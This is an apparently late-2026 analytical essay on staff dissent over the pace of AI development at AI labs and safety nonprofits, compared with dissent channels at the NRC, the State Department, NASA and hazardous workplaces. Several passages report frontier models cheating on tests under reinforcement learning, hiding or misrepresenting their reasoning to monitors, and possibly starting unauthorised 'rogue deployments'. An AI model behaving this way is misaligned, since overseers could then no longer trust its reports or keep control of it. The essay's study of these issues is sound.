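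Amodei and Altman both publicly accepted that the danger existed when they signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so *Cómo los empleados dentro de Anthropic y OpenAI vienen alertando* (Isaac, 2026) is too generous in crediting employees with being the first to express public concern. Staff did, however, say how frightened they were in 2026 before their executives did.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says that after a few candidates do so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This combines Hirschman's exit and voice, because the candidates go elsewhere and explain why. If he is right, worried researchers could influence several companies at once with little effort. But the claim also makes Anthropic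 look good, and Amodei does not name the practices or the companies in that passage.

Critics suspected commercial motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow, and questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. 정 (2026), in *'AI 안전' 놓고 갈린 빅테크⋯경쟁사끼리도 손잡았다*, cited a Financial Times finding that Anthropic had spent $3.53 million lobbying the federal government in the first half of 2026, about triple its spending a year earlier. OpenAI had spent $2.22 million, about double its spending a year earlier. The newspaper thought that both companies wanted to head off excessive regulation and gain influence over the rules.

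It is harder to explain the September statements as attempts to please investors and customers. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and looking responsible might have reassured some investors, but a promise to go slower could also have reduced the company's expected sales. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the pledges had unsettled some of the companies' customers. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, which meant giving up, or at least delaying, a great deal of money.

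### The September rift

People who agreed that AI should slow down still disagreed about how. 정, citing the Financial Times and others, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had discussed independent testing and common standards, possibly under an industry-funded body. Elon Musk supported a slower pace but didn't want the big AI companies to lead the rule-making. Mark Zuckerberg did not object to independent tests of Meta's models, but he opposed making every company follow the same rules and pace. He argued that competition and legal liability already give companies enough reason to build safe AI.

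Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed with the letter and still opposed a common pace in September, although the company's chief scientist and 61 of his colleagues had signed. Senior leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic had signed or endorsed the letter, and they went on to propose slowdowns. This difference is what we would expect if the leaders' own opinions mattered more than the signatures. But Meta also had far fewer signers than either company, so its staff put less pressure on their employer.

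### Disputes over unreleased models

By November some employees wanted to go much further than their leaders. For *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others said the companies should stop training new models entirely.

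The sources worried particularly about reinforcement learning, because a model rewarded for passing tests can learn to cheat on them, and more capable models are better at cheating. They also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them or wrote a misleading version of it. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam had made a related point in September, writing that models had become so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe nobody is watching (quoted in Wright, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*).

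One suggestion was to keep future frontier models inside the companies rather than release them. This would protect the public from misuse, but a company could still use a withheld model to build a better one, and outsiders would know less about what it could do. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

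Neither company agreed to stop training. Researchers and employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. Mills's sources were anonymous and included people outside the two companies, so we can't tell from the article what share of staff wanted a halt. It does show that the disagreement had moved from whether AI was dangerous to whether the companies should build the next model.

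On November 30, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. If US companies are three months apart, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of the leader's advantage.

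Of the year's training decisions, this delay is the one staff are most likely to have influenced. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had led to it, which removes the main rival explanation for the summer's pauses. Evan Hubinger had warned in September that "the speed of development is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". But he was quoting Amodei's essay with approval, so he may simply have agreed with the chief executive. Lotz did not report that staff had asked for the delay or that executives had resisted it.

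Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model in research to make future models more capable. The wait responds to the fear of recursive self-improvement, but it is far shorter than the year or two that Amodei had said would greatly reduce the risk.

In the same essay he called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Wright reported that he had promised, in a statement after the company listed its shares, that it would "not bend to either business or political pressure". Staff who want a halt therefore have to convince him that nobody can build AI safely, which is much harder than getting another few weeks for security work.

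### A limit on capability

Also on November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

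They may have been responding partly to the debates that Mills had described six days earlier. But Pachocki proposed the measure, and OpenAI had published it before Mills's article appeared. Altman had called it the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. The idea is easier to trace to Pachocki, a chief scientist with ready access to Altman, than to employees who wanted to stop training.

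Pachocki's measure, perplexity, shows how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Companies might agree, for example, not to train a model with a perplexity below 5 on a given set of texts until they have shown that they can control it. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #196* that OpenAI also published figures on how its models' perplexity had improved over time and asked other companies to do the same.

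Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic who had also signed the July letter, replied on December 4. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push them towards more reinforcement learning. A company could train a model until it reached the limit of 5, then use reinforcement learning to make it a far better hacker without improving its text predictions. If Kaplan is right, the proposed limit would encourage the kind of training that worried Mills's sources most.

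## How have AI safety nonprofits handled disagreement about a pause?

AI safety nonprofits don't train frontier models, so their staff argue about what the organization should say in public, which companies it should work with and whose money it should take. A researcher might want their employer to call for a worldwide halt, while the director fears losing a major donor or access to unreleased models.

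Donors and access therefore matter to a nonprofit much as revenue matters to a company. Three well-known nonprofits depend on them in different ways.

| Organization | Who pays for it | What it gets from AI companies | Position on a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Donors | Little that it needs | Wants a worldwide shutdown of frontier development |
| Epoch AI | Mostly one donor | Some paid contracts | Neutral |
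| METR | Many donors | Access to unreleased models, free use of released ones | None in its mission statement |

### MIRI's turn towards a halt

For many years, MIRI was best known for technical alignment research. In January 2024, the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained that the organization thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction. But the release of ChatGPT seemed to have made policymakers more willing to discuss the danger. MIRI now wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, and its *April 2024 Newsletter* added that the halt should last "a very long time".

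MIRI's change of strategy also changed its staff. According to Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, MIRI began 2024 with two people in communications and had hired three more by the end of April. At the end of June it parted ways with its Agent Foundations team, which did theoretical work on how intelligent agents reason. Abram Demski, who lost his job, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that engaging with the decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year.

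Demski evidently had a chance to take part in the decision, but that doesn't show that he or anyone else on the team opposed a halt. Someone can want governments to stop AI development and still think theoretical research is worth funding. MIRI ended the team, so the team's departure wasn't exit in Hirschman's sense.

MIRI's leaders could change direction without first winning over every donor because they expected to end 2024 with about $16 million in reserve, enough to last just over two years. But the reserves didn't protect a research team that no longer fitted the strategy.

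Some readers of the January announcement doubted that the plan would work. One asked whether people recruited for their technical skills could do policy work, a problem MIRI partly solved by hiring different people. Another predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would put people off technical research. The effect on research is hard to check, because nobody knows who would otherwise have gone into the field.

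Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, gave MIRI's objective as "Shut it Down". Staff can still speak for themselves on at least some subjects. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one employee labelled a comment about the Agent Foundations team "opinion of an employee". A better test of MIRI's tolerance for disagreement would be whether an employee could publicly oppose the shutdown and keep the job.

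Groups founded to demand a pause have less reason to argue about whether to support one, because they recruit people who already do. They differ more over tactics. PauseAI keeps its protests legal, whereas members of another group, Stop AI, have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. There is little public information about how such groups settle internal disagreements.

### Three Epoch researchers who wanted faster AI

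In April 2025, three staff who wanted AI to automate work sooner left Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces where AI models can practise doing people's jobs. Fortune reported that the company's stated aim was to "enable the full automation of the economy", and the company described its potential market as "absurdly large", since American workers earn about $18 trillion a year.

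There is no public sign that the three had fallen out with Epoch. Epoch wished them luck on X, and its director, Jaime Sevilla, also supported faster AI development, though he stressed that this was his own view, not Epoch's. He stayed because he thought his work there did more good than a job at a leading AI company would.

The anger came from outside Epoch. Some people in the effective altruism movement, which provides much of the money for AI safety, complained that safety funding had supported people who would now speed up AI. One asked whether Epoch should return donations if its views had changed since it raised them. In February 2023 Epoch was raising money to last until September 2025, and its staff could change their minds about AI in that time. Sevilla said that he had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more.

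Others replied that Epoch had produced the research its donors paid for, and that the founders of Mechanize had been open about their scepticism. This seems a good defence unless Epoch promised donors something more. If donors could reclaim their money whenever they disliked a conclusion, researchers would have a reason to avoid reaching it. Shorter grants would make donors less likely to fund work they no longer support, but would also give them more power over what staff feel able to say.

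Sevilla's objection to a long delay was partly personal. He wrote that he wouldn't accept a 100-year delay even if it cut the risk of AI being bad for the world from 15% to 1%, because everyone he knew would probably be dead by then. He would seriously consider it if the delay cut the risk a hundredfold. Some critics called this selfish, and he was frustrated that people seemed to expect him to pretend he didn't put those closest to him first. It can be awkward to oppose slowing down among people who fund and work on AI safety, just as managers at a company may resent an employee who wants to slow down.

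Epoch AI now takes no side in the disagreement. Epoch's *Support us* describes the staff as "split on whether advancing AI will ultimately be good for the world" and the organization as neutral. Epoch doesn't lobby or recommend policies. For example, it might estimate how many developers a limit on computing power would affect, but it wouldn't advise a government to adopt the limit.

Epoch's policy of neutrality lets people who want a pause work on the same data as people who want faster development. It also means that an employee who becomes convinced that a halt is urgent can't get Epoch to say so without overturning the policy. Epoch acknowledges that its neutrality doesn't make the effects of its work neutral. It developed a mathematics benchmark with OpenAI, and benchmarks help developers see where their models need to improve.

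Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has provided more than 95% of the donations for which Epoch lists an amount, or about $47.8 million since June 2022. Losing a donor that large could hurt Epoch more than losing any employee. But Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $22.7 million in October 2026, a year and a half after the Mechanize founders left, so Epoch clearly didn't lose its main source of money over the dispute.

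Epoch has also done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. It holds some shares in AI and semiconductor companies, reasoning that any gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. A pause would probably reduce the value of those shares, so Epoch has a small financial interest in continued AI development.

### From Open Philanthropy to Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, but not in protest against the funder. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* he credited it with "a truly rare degree of good" and thanked it for supporting his independent writing. His doubts were about Anthropic. He thought that the technology that companies like it were building had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

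Carlsmith also supported the right kind of global ban on superintelligence until people understood far better how to build it safely. When a reader asked why he hadn't signed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban, he replied that he was unsure about its demand for strong public support and might still sign.

He agreed on terms for speaking publicly before he started. Anthropic must approve what he writes about his work there. He can write about anything else, including AI, without approval if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He keeps the communications staff informally updated. He said that if he couldn't write as much as he wanted, he would see that as a strong reason to leave.

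The agreement has allowed Carlsmith to write about slowing AI down. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he examined ways to limit AI capability and noted that he was not speaking for Anthropic. But he was already a well-known writer when he negotiated these terms, and a junior researcher with no other offers might not get them.

Joining a company also gave Carlsmith a financial stake that a job at a nonprofit wouldn't have. One reader argued that someone who helps judge whether Claude is safe shouldn't lose money for concluding that it isn't. Carlsmith accepted that shares could bias an employee, especially over a decision as expensive as dropping out of the AI race. He decided to take the shares for now, partly to give money away and help his family, and to reconsider if his role changed.

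Holden Karnofsky, who had overseen grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, also gave an ordinary reason for leaving in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, which was that his work no longer involved much grantmaking. He later joined Anthropic, and an interviewer asked him how capable AI would have to become before the company halted development. Karnofsky declined to speak for Anthropic but said that if he ran an AI company, capability alone would not decide the matter. He would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of harmful goals. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on whether stopping would prompt governments and rivals to act or only draw their ridicule.

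Neither departure is evidence of a dispute at Open Philanthropy over a pause. Little is public about how its staff argued over one, or whether their arguments changed which groups it funded.

### What METR's staff may say

METR studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their models, and it needs the developers' help to do so. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made by their employees or at their direction. But the companies give it a lot of free use of their models, and only they can let it test a model before release.

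Twelve of the 15 evaluation reports listed in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* came from partnerships with the developer. The other three covered models that anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, so METR didn't need permission to test them.

Access comes with limits on what staff can say. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), they may comment on AI companies using only public information. Except in official communications, they should also avoid sweeping claims, such as that no company has a model close to doing a certain task. The policy warns against forecasting on public prediction markets on topics where they may have inside knowledge. New staff practise answering sensitive questions in mock conversations.

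The published extracts contain no rule about calling for a pause. A researcher could presumably argue for a pause by citing METR's public reports. But a researcher who changed their mind because of tests on an unreleased model couldn't give that as the reason. Listeners also can't tell whether a researcher who says nothing has seen nothing alarming or has seen something they aren't free to describe.

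Beth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that many researchers, herself included, felt they could share their honest criticisms of AI companies only with a few trusted people. She blamed confidentiality agreements and the companies' informal power. She thought a non-disparagement agreement she had signed had probably affected her too, mainly because she wanted companies to see that she kept her word and could be trusted with secrets.

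Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which they run without people's knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made these deployments very hard to shut down.

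The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But each could withdraw without METR telling anyone, so readers can't know whether another company took part and dropped out. The companies could also remove confidential details about themselves, and METR mentioned the removals only if it thought the details were highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither easy to defend nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

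METR said it had made some of these choices to keep good relationships with the companies, but that it stood by its conclusions. This defence is partly reasonable, since METR could have reported much less without access. One reader objected that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation. In the game described earlier, that is the position of an employee who would lose too much by leaving and whom the employer could easily do without.

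Suppose that if METR insists on publishing one embarrassing detail, it has a 10% chance of losing a company's cooperation, which would otherwise produce 20 equally useful findings. On average, METR would lose two findings to publish one, so it should give way. The same calculation would favour giving way over the next detail too, which is how the officials Thomson described kept putting off their objections to the Vietnam War.

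METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public. Those standards would help most if the company and the assessor agreed on them before testing began, when neither knew which details would be embarrassing.

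## How do other high-risk institutions handle formal dissent?

Staff at AI companies and nonprofits have mostly argued about the pace of development in meetings, memos and public posts. Some older institutions use written procedures that specify who may object, who must reply and whether work continues in the meantime. Four of these procedures, from a nuclear regulator, a foreign ministry, a space agency and hazardous workplaces, give some idea of what such rules can achieve.

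### Differing opinions at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects nuclear reactors. Its staff can challenge a decision by filing a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO), under a program that dates from 1980. For example, an inspector who thinks the agency was wrong to let a damaged reactor keep running could file a DPO. The NRC (2023) set out the steps in a management directive.

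1. The inspector normally talks to a supervisor first, then sends a form to the program's manager explaining what is wrong with the decision, how it affects safety and what the agency should do instead.
2. The program manager has 10 business days to decide whether to accept the objection, and about 10 more to try to settle it by bringing the inspector and the decision-maker together.
3. If that fails, the agency has 10 business days to appoint a panel, usually of three people. One normally comes from a list the inspector proposes. The chair can't be the inspector's boss or the boss's boss, and the panel should if possible exclude anyone who helped to make the original decision.
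4. The panel has 75 business days to report. A senior manager, normally the head of the office that made the decision, then has 30 to reply in writing with reasons.
5. If still dissatisfied, the inspector can appeal to the agency's top executive or, for some offices, to the commissioners.

These deadlines are goals. Before the appeal, they add up to 135 business days, or about six months. Almost any employee or contractor can file, although contractors can't appeal. The program doesn't take anonymous objections, but a manager can file an objection for an employee who wants to stay unnamed. The directive prohibits reprisals, including worse performance reviews.

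A formal objection doesn't automatically stop work. Senior officials are supposed to act if the objection suggests an immediate danger, but otherwise the decision stands and the inspector has to help carry it out. The panel only gives advice, and the senior manager can reject it.

Case DPO-2013-002 was close to a demand for a pause. Michael Peck, formerly the chief resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, thought the NRC had not dealt properly with new evidence about earthquakes there. He wanted the plant shut down until its operator could show that it would withstand them. The NRC accepted the case for review on July 31, 2013, and the plant stayed open during the review. The NRC dismissed his objection in September 2014, according to *Nuclear regulator again rebuffs safety inspectors concerns of quake safety* (2014), a statement by Friends of the Earth, a campaign group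 that wanted the plant closed.

Another case concerned the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, which the NRC had allowed to run for up to 62 days with one emergency generator out of action. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making*, a critic's account, reports that the panel reviewing the objection had one member from the objector's list and three whom management chose. A majority sided with management. But the panel made 18 observations about how the agency had reached its decision, and recommended better guidance if operators more often split up their requests as Palo Verde had. An objector can therefore lose and still improve how the agency makes later decisions.

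It is hard to say how often a DPO changes the decision. In a blog post, the NRC (2014) reported that staff had filed 28 since 2004 and it had decided 24, but not how many decisions it had reversed. Nine of the 12 filers who still worked there answered its survey. All nine said management had heard their views, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. These results are encouraging, but the survey left out filers who had quit, who may well have been less happy.

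An earlier audit, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000), was much less favourable. Auditors interviewed 27 people who had used the program or a related, less formal procedure, and only nine thought the agency had directly addressed their issue. One objection had been open for about nine years. An office director who was supposed to reply within seven days of receiving a panel's advice took seven months. A former employee complained that a panel included someone whose task was to check their own calculations.

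### Who is afraid to use it?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has measured its staff's fear of dissenting unusually carefully. NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) includes an internal study of reprisals. According to the study, some staff in 1994 described filing a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) as "suicidal to your career". In a 2015 survey, about 62% of staff were willing to use the DPO program or the agency's procedure for objecting to draft decisions. About 15% were unwilling, and 82% of those, or roughly one in eight of all staff, gave fear of the consequences as a reason.

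Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) described a survey in which three quarters of staff who had objected to drafts reported poor performance reviews afterwards, and 63% felt excluded from work activities. Only 32% thought the agency had fully considered their views.

These were small surveys of what people believed had happened to them. The inspector general confirmed that several employees had received lower ratings soon after objecting, but couldn't establish that their objections were the cause. The internal study found only about five formal reports of reprisal in three years, although it noted that frightened employees may not report reprisals either.

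### A faster procedure

Others complained that the NRC spent too much effort on dissent. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) argued that the agency should hear differing views without using "disproportionate resources", and should spend more on the views that matter more for safety.

In March 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cut its goal for deciding a differing professional opinion, a formal objection by staff, from 135 business days to between 11 and 21, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). The agency now ranks each objection by its importance to safety, and staff assigned to an objection work on nothing else until they finish. Mike King, the agency's top executive, said that many past objections had not been very significant for safety and that the new process would be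 just as thorough.

Speed can matter greatly to an objector. If an AI company released a new model every two months, an answer that took six months would arrive three models later. But a dispute about the geology under a reactor may need more than four weeks. Because of the ranking, an early judgement about an objection's importance also affects how closely anyone examines it.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

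American diplomats who oppose a policy can carry it out anyway, ask for a different assignment, resign or write to the secretary of state through the Dissent Channel. The channel grew out of the Vietnam War. Fifty Foreign Service officers signed a letter in 1970 against the invasion of Cambodia. President Nixon called a senior official to demand that he fire them, but they kept their jobs. In February 1971, the State Department gave its officers a right to dissent "without fear of pressure or penalty", as The Foreign Service Journal (2023) recounts.

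The American Foreign Service Association's *The State Department Dissent Channel* reports that the first detailed instructions, issued that November, told staff to keep dissent in-house, at least at first. The head of the Open Forum, a staff group, objected that the department didn't have to act on the dissent it received. The department officially created the channel in April 1972 and made the Policy Planning Staff, the secretary's in-house strategists, responsible for handling the messages.

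For example, a diplomat who thinks the United States should stop arming a particular government would write to that office. It has two working days to acknowledge the message and 30 to 60 working days to send a substantive reply, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). State Department rules (1998) opened the channel to American employees of the department and several related agencies, but not to contractors, retired staff or foreign employees.

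If a diplomat objected to weapons transfers through the State Department's Dissent Channel, the transfers would continue while the diplomat waited for a reply. The rules forbid reprisals, and the department's inspector general can investigate misuse of the channel. The department also exempts dissent messages from the review it requires for employees' public statements. But nobody independent judges the dispute, because the Policy Planning Staff, which handles the messages, works for the secretary whose policy the diplomat opposes.

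The best-known dissents had little visible effect:

- *Vietnam.* The channel opened when most American troops had already left, and there is no public sign that a message sent through it shortened the war. An earlier dissent, from April 1971, concerned East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. Archer Blood, the consul general there, and 20 of his staff protested against American silence while Pakistan's army killed civilians. Nixon kept supporting Pakistan and had Blood recalled.
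- *Syria.* In June 2016, 51 diplomats called for air strikes on the Syrian government to push it towards serious peace talks. John Kerry, the secretary of state, met some of them, but President Obama did not order the strikes. President Trump did bomb a Syrian air base in April 2017, but in response to a chemical attack.
- *The travel order.* In January 2017 about 1,000 staff signed a dissent against Trump's order barring travellers from seven mainly Muslim countries. The White House press secretary said they should "get with the program or they can go". The administration did rewrite the order, but only after courts had blocked it.

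The Congressional Research Service concluded that dissent messages "may rarely impact foreign policy", but warned that few of them are public. The public ones may also overrepresent failures, because diplomats have more reason to leak a message when they think it is failing. The Foreign Service Journal maintains that recent dissents have led to new policies and changed existing ones, but outsiders can't check this because the messages are still classified.

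### NASA and the space shuttle

On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, tried to stop the next morning's launch of Challenger. The forecast was for a night well below freezing, and they feared that the cold would keep the rubber seals in the boosters from working. At first the company backed them and advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C).

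NASA managers challenged this advice on a conference call, and Thiokol asked for a break to discuss it. During the break a senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then approved the launch without giving the engineers a vote. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so a manager in Utah signed it instead. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. The NASA officials who made the final decision to launch hadn't known about Thiokol's original advice.

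Thiokol could have stopped the launch, because NASA's managers were unwilling to launch against its recommendation. But Thiokol's managers decided what to recommend, and they didn't want to upset an important customer. The engineers had no way to take their objection past their managers to the top of NASA.

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. A piece of foam had hit its wing during launch, and engineers wanted images from military satellites or telescopes to see the damage. Managers didn't pursue the request, and seven more astronauts died when the shuttle broke up on its return. Investigators recommended an independent technical authority, and NASA later adopted a formal procedure for dissent.

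Under NASA's formal dissent procedure, members of a team can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and raise a formal dissent. Suppose an engineer thinks a valve needs another test before launch and the project manager doesn't. Together they write down the facts they agree on, each side's reasons and what each recommends. They send this to the next level of management and notify the level above that. If time is short, they can present the case orally. The engineer receives a documented decision and can keep appealing, as far as the head of the agency. There is no fixed deadline, and the rules forbid retribution.

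NASA has "technical authorities" for engineering, safety and health. They have their own chain of command and funding outside the project, so a project manager who is behind schedule can't simply overrule them.

Two launches of the space shuttle Discovery show how formal dissent can work. In 2006 NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer recorded their opposition to a launch because foam might again come loose. NASA's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not take the matter further, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle flew safely. In 2009 engineers disagreed about whether a valve was safe after a similar one had broken on the previous flight. NASA delayed the launch from February to March while they did more tests.

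Someone worried about an AI training run might hope for a result like the 2009 delay. However, the engineers argued their case largely in ordinary launch reviews, and NASA might have waited even without a formal dissent procedure. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, a review for the NRC, noted that NASA measured how well its procedure performed only through questions in staff surveys.

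Protection for contractors' staff is particularly important at NASA, since the engineers who tried to stop the Challenger launch worked for a contractor, Thiokol. The company demoted one of them, McDonald, after he testified about the night before the launch, and reversed the decision only under pressure from Congress. The law now protects contractors' employees from reprisals, but GAO, Congress's audit office, found that NASA's guidance was not clear enough about when the protection applied.

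### Letting any worker stop the job

At Toyota's car factories, an assembly worker who notices a badly fitted door can pull a cord without first convincing a manager. A team leader comes over at once. If the two of them can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that section, the line stops.

Some hazardous industries give workers a similar power over dangerous jobs. A 2013 federal rule requires companies drilling for oil and gas in American waters to let everyone on site, including contractors, stop work that poses an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. If a deckhand sees a crane lifting a load on a frayed cable and calls a halt, the crane operator must comply immediately. A designated person in charge then decides when the work is safe to resume and records the decision in writing. The rule forbids reprisals against the deckhand.

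In most other American workplaces, the law protects a narrower right to refuse a dangerous task. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld this protection for two men who had refused to step onto a wire screen that a colleague had recently fallen through to his death. The right applies only when employees reasonably fear death or serious injury and there is too little time for an official inspection. It gives them no general right to stop others from doing the task.

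The power to stop work helps only if people use it. BP and its contractor Transocean had stop-work policies when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people. Hours earlier, the crew had seen worrying results from a pressure test of the well but accepted a mistaken explanation for them and carried on. There is little public data on how often workers in any industry stop a job or how often they turn out to be right.

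These powers also deal with immediate, visible hazards. The deckhand can stop one lift but can't stop the company from drilling in deeper water. Most objections to the pace of AI development are closer to an objection to drilling deeper than to an objection to a single lift.

### Can a channel absorb dissent?

Critics argue that an official channel can keep objectors busy until it is too late to change the decision. An employee spends months preparing a case, feels obliged to wait for an answer and tells nobody outside. Meanwhile, the employer can point to the channel as proof that it listens. James Thomson wrote that George Ball's role as the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam had much the same effect.

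The people Harrison interviewed at the NRC for his review largely agreed that the agency should keep its dissent procedures even if they had never changed a decision, because staff deserve a formal hearing and a response. This is a reasonable defence of the procedures as a way of treating people decently, but it would hardly satisfy someone who thinks the decision could kill people.

Harrison also pointed out that nobody can count the disagreements that staff and managers settle informally among thousands of decisions each year. A manager who expects a panel to examine a weak argument might fix it first, so the channel could have an effect even when nobody files an objection. Besides using the NRC's procedure, staff can take safety concerns to the inspector general or Congress.

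The review suggests that the two sides want different things from a channel. People who had filed objections mainly worried about whether the procedures were effective, while the managers who decided the cases mainly worried about the workload. The 2026 reform helps managers most. It also deals with the delays that filers complained about in 2000, but the panel's advice helps filers only if managers accept it.

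### Answers, judges and the power to stop

| Procedure | Duty to answer | Independent judge | Power to stop | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC's DPO program | Yes, in writing, with a goal of 11 to 21 business days | Partly: a panel advises, but a manager decides | No | No count of reversals; seven of nine filers said it added value |
| Dissent Channel | Yes, within 30 to 60 working days | No | No | Little visible effect in the few public cases |
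| NASA's formal dissent | Yes, but with no fixed deadline | Partly: separate technical authorities, but the head of NASA can overrule them | Partly: objections can hold up a launch until senior managers decide | One launch delayed, another went ahead |
| Stop-work authority | Yes, at once | No: a manager on site decides when to restart | Yes | Immediate halts, but nobody used it on Deepwater Horizon |

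Of the three features, the power to stop work is most clearly associated with changed decisions. This is partly true by definition, because a deckhand who halts a lift has already changed the decision to proceed. The power also puts the burden of persuasion on whoever wants to resume the work, whereas Peck had to persuade the NRC while Diablo Canyon kept running.

A duty to answer seems to achieve little by itself. The Dissent Channel has had clear deadlines, but its public record is the worst of the four. The evidence on independent judges is even thinner, because neither the NRC nor NASA gives them the final say. NASA's technical authorities did make sure that Griffin knew about the objections in 2006, whereas the Thiokol engineers' objections in 1986 never reached the top launch officials.

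This evidence is weak because it comes from four very different institutions and secrecy hides many of the outcomes. The kind of decision could also explain the pattern better than the procedure does. Stopping a crane for 20 minutes is much easier than reversing a president's policy on Syria, and no employer in these examples let an ordinary employee halt its whole strategy.

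## Which designs would let dissent about pace change decisions at AI organizations?

OpenAI and Anthropic both have formal procedures for staff with safety concerns, but neither has published one that lets an employee pause a training run, as a deckhand on an oil rig can stop a crane.

### What the companies have now

| Procedure or body | Who can set it in motion | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy on raising concerns | Anyone who works for OpenAI | Compliance staff, who can pass a concern upwards |
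| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Executives presenting a release, or Compliance | Members of the board |
| Anthropic's reporting procedure | Staff who suspect a breach of its safety framework | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the board |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | No published route for staff | Trustees who own no shares in the company |
| Google DeepMind's safety councils | Teams whose tests show a dangerous capability | Senior staff |

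None of these designs is publicly known to have stopped a training run or a release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results, but nothing public suggests that the board's committee forced that decision.

The policy OpenAI (2026) issued in January covers any good-faith concern that its technology could harm people, including "emerging risk from new model capabilities", so an objection to the pace of development could qualify. AIWI, a group that campaigns for better whistleblowing policies, rated the policy the most comprehensive at any frontier company in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

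OpenAI's policy sets looser rules for handling safety concerns than for handling reports of misconduct. If an employee reports a colleague for taking bribes, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. If the employee reports that the next model is too dangerous to train, there is no deadline. Compliance consults experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they are, it can close the matter without judging whether the decision is good. It can also pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

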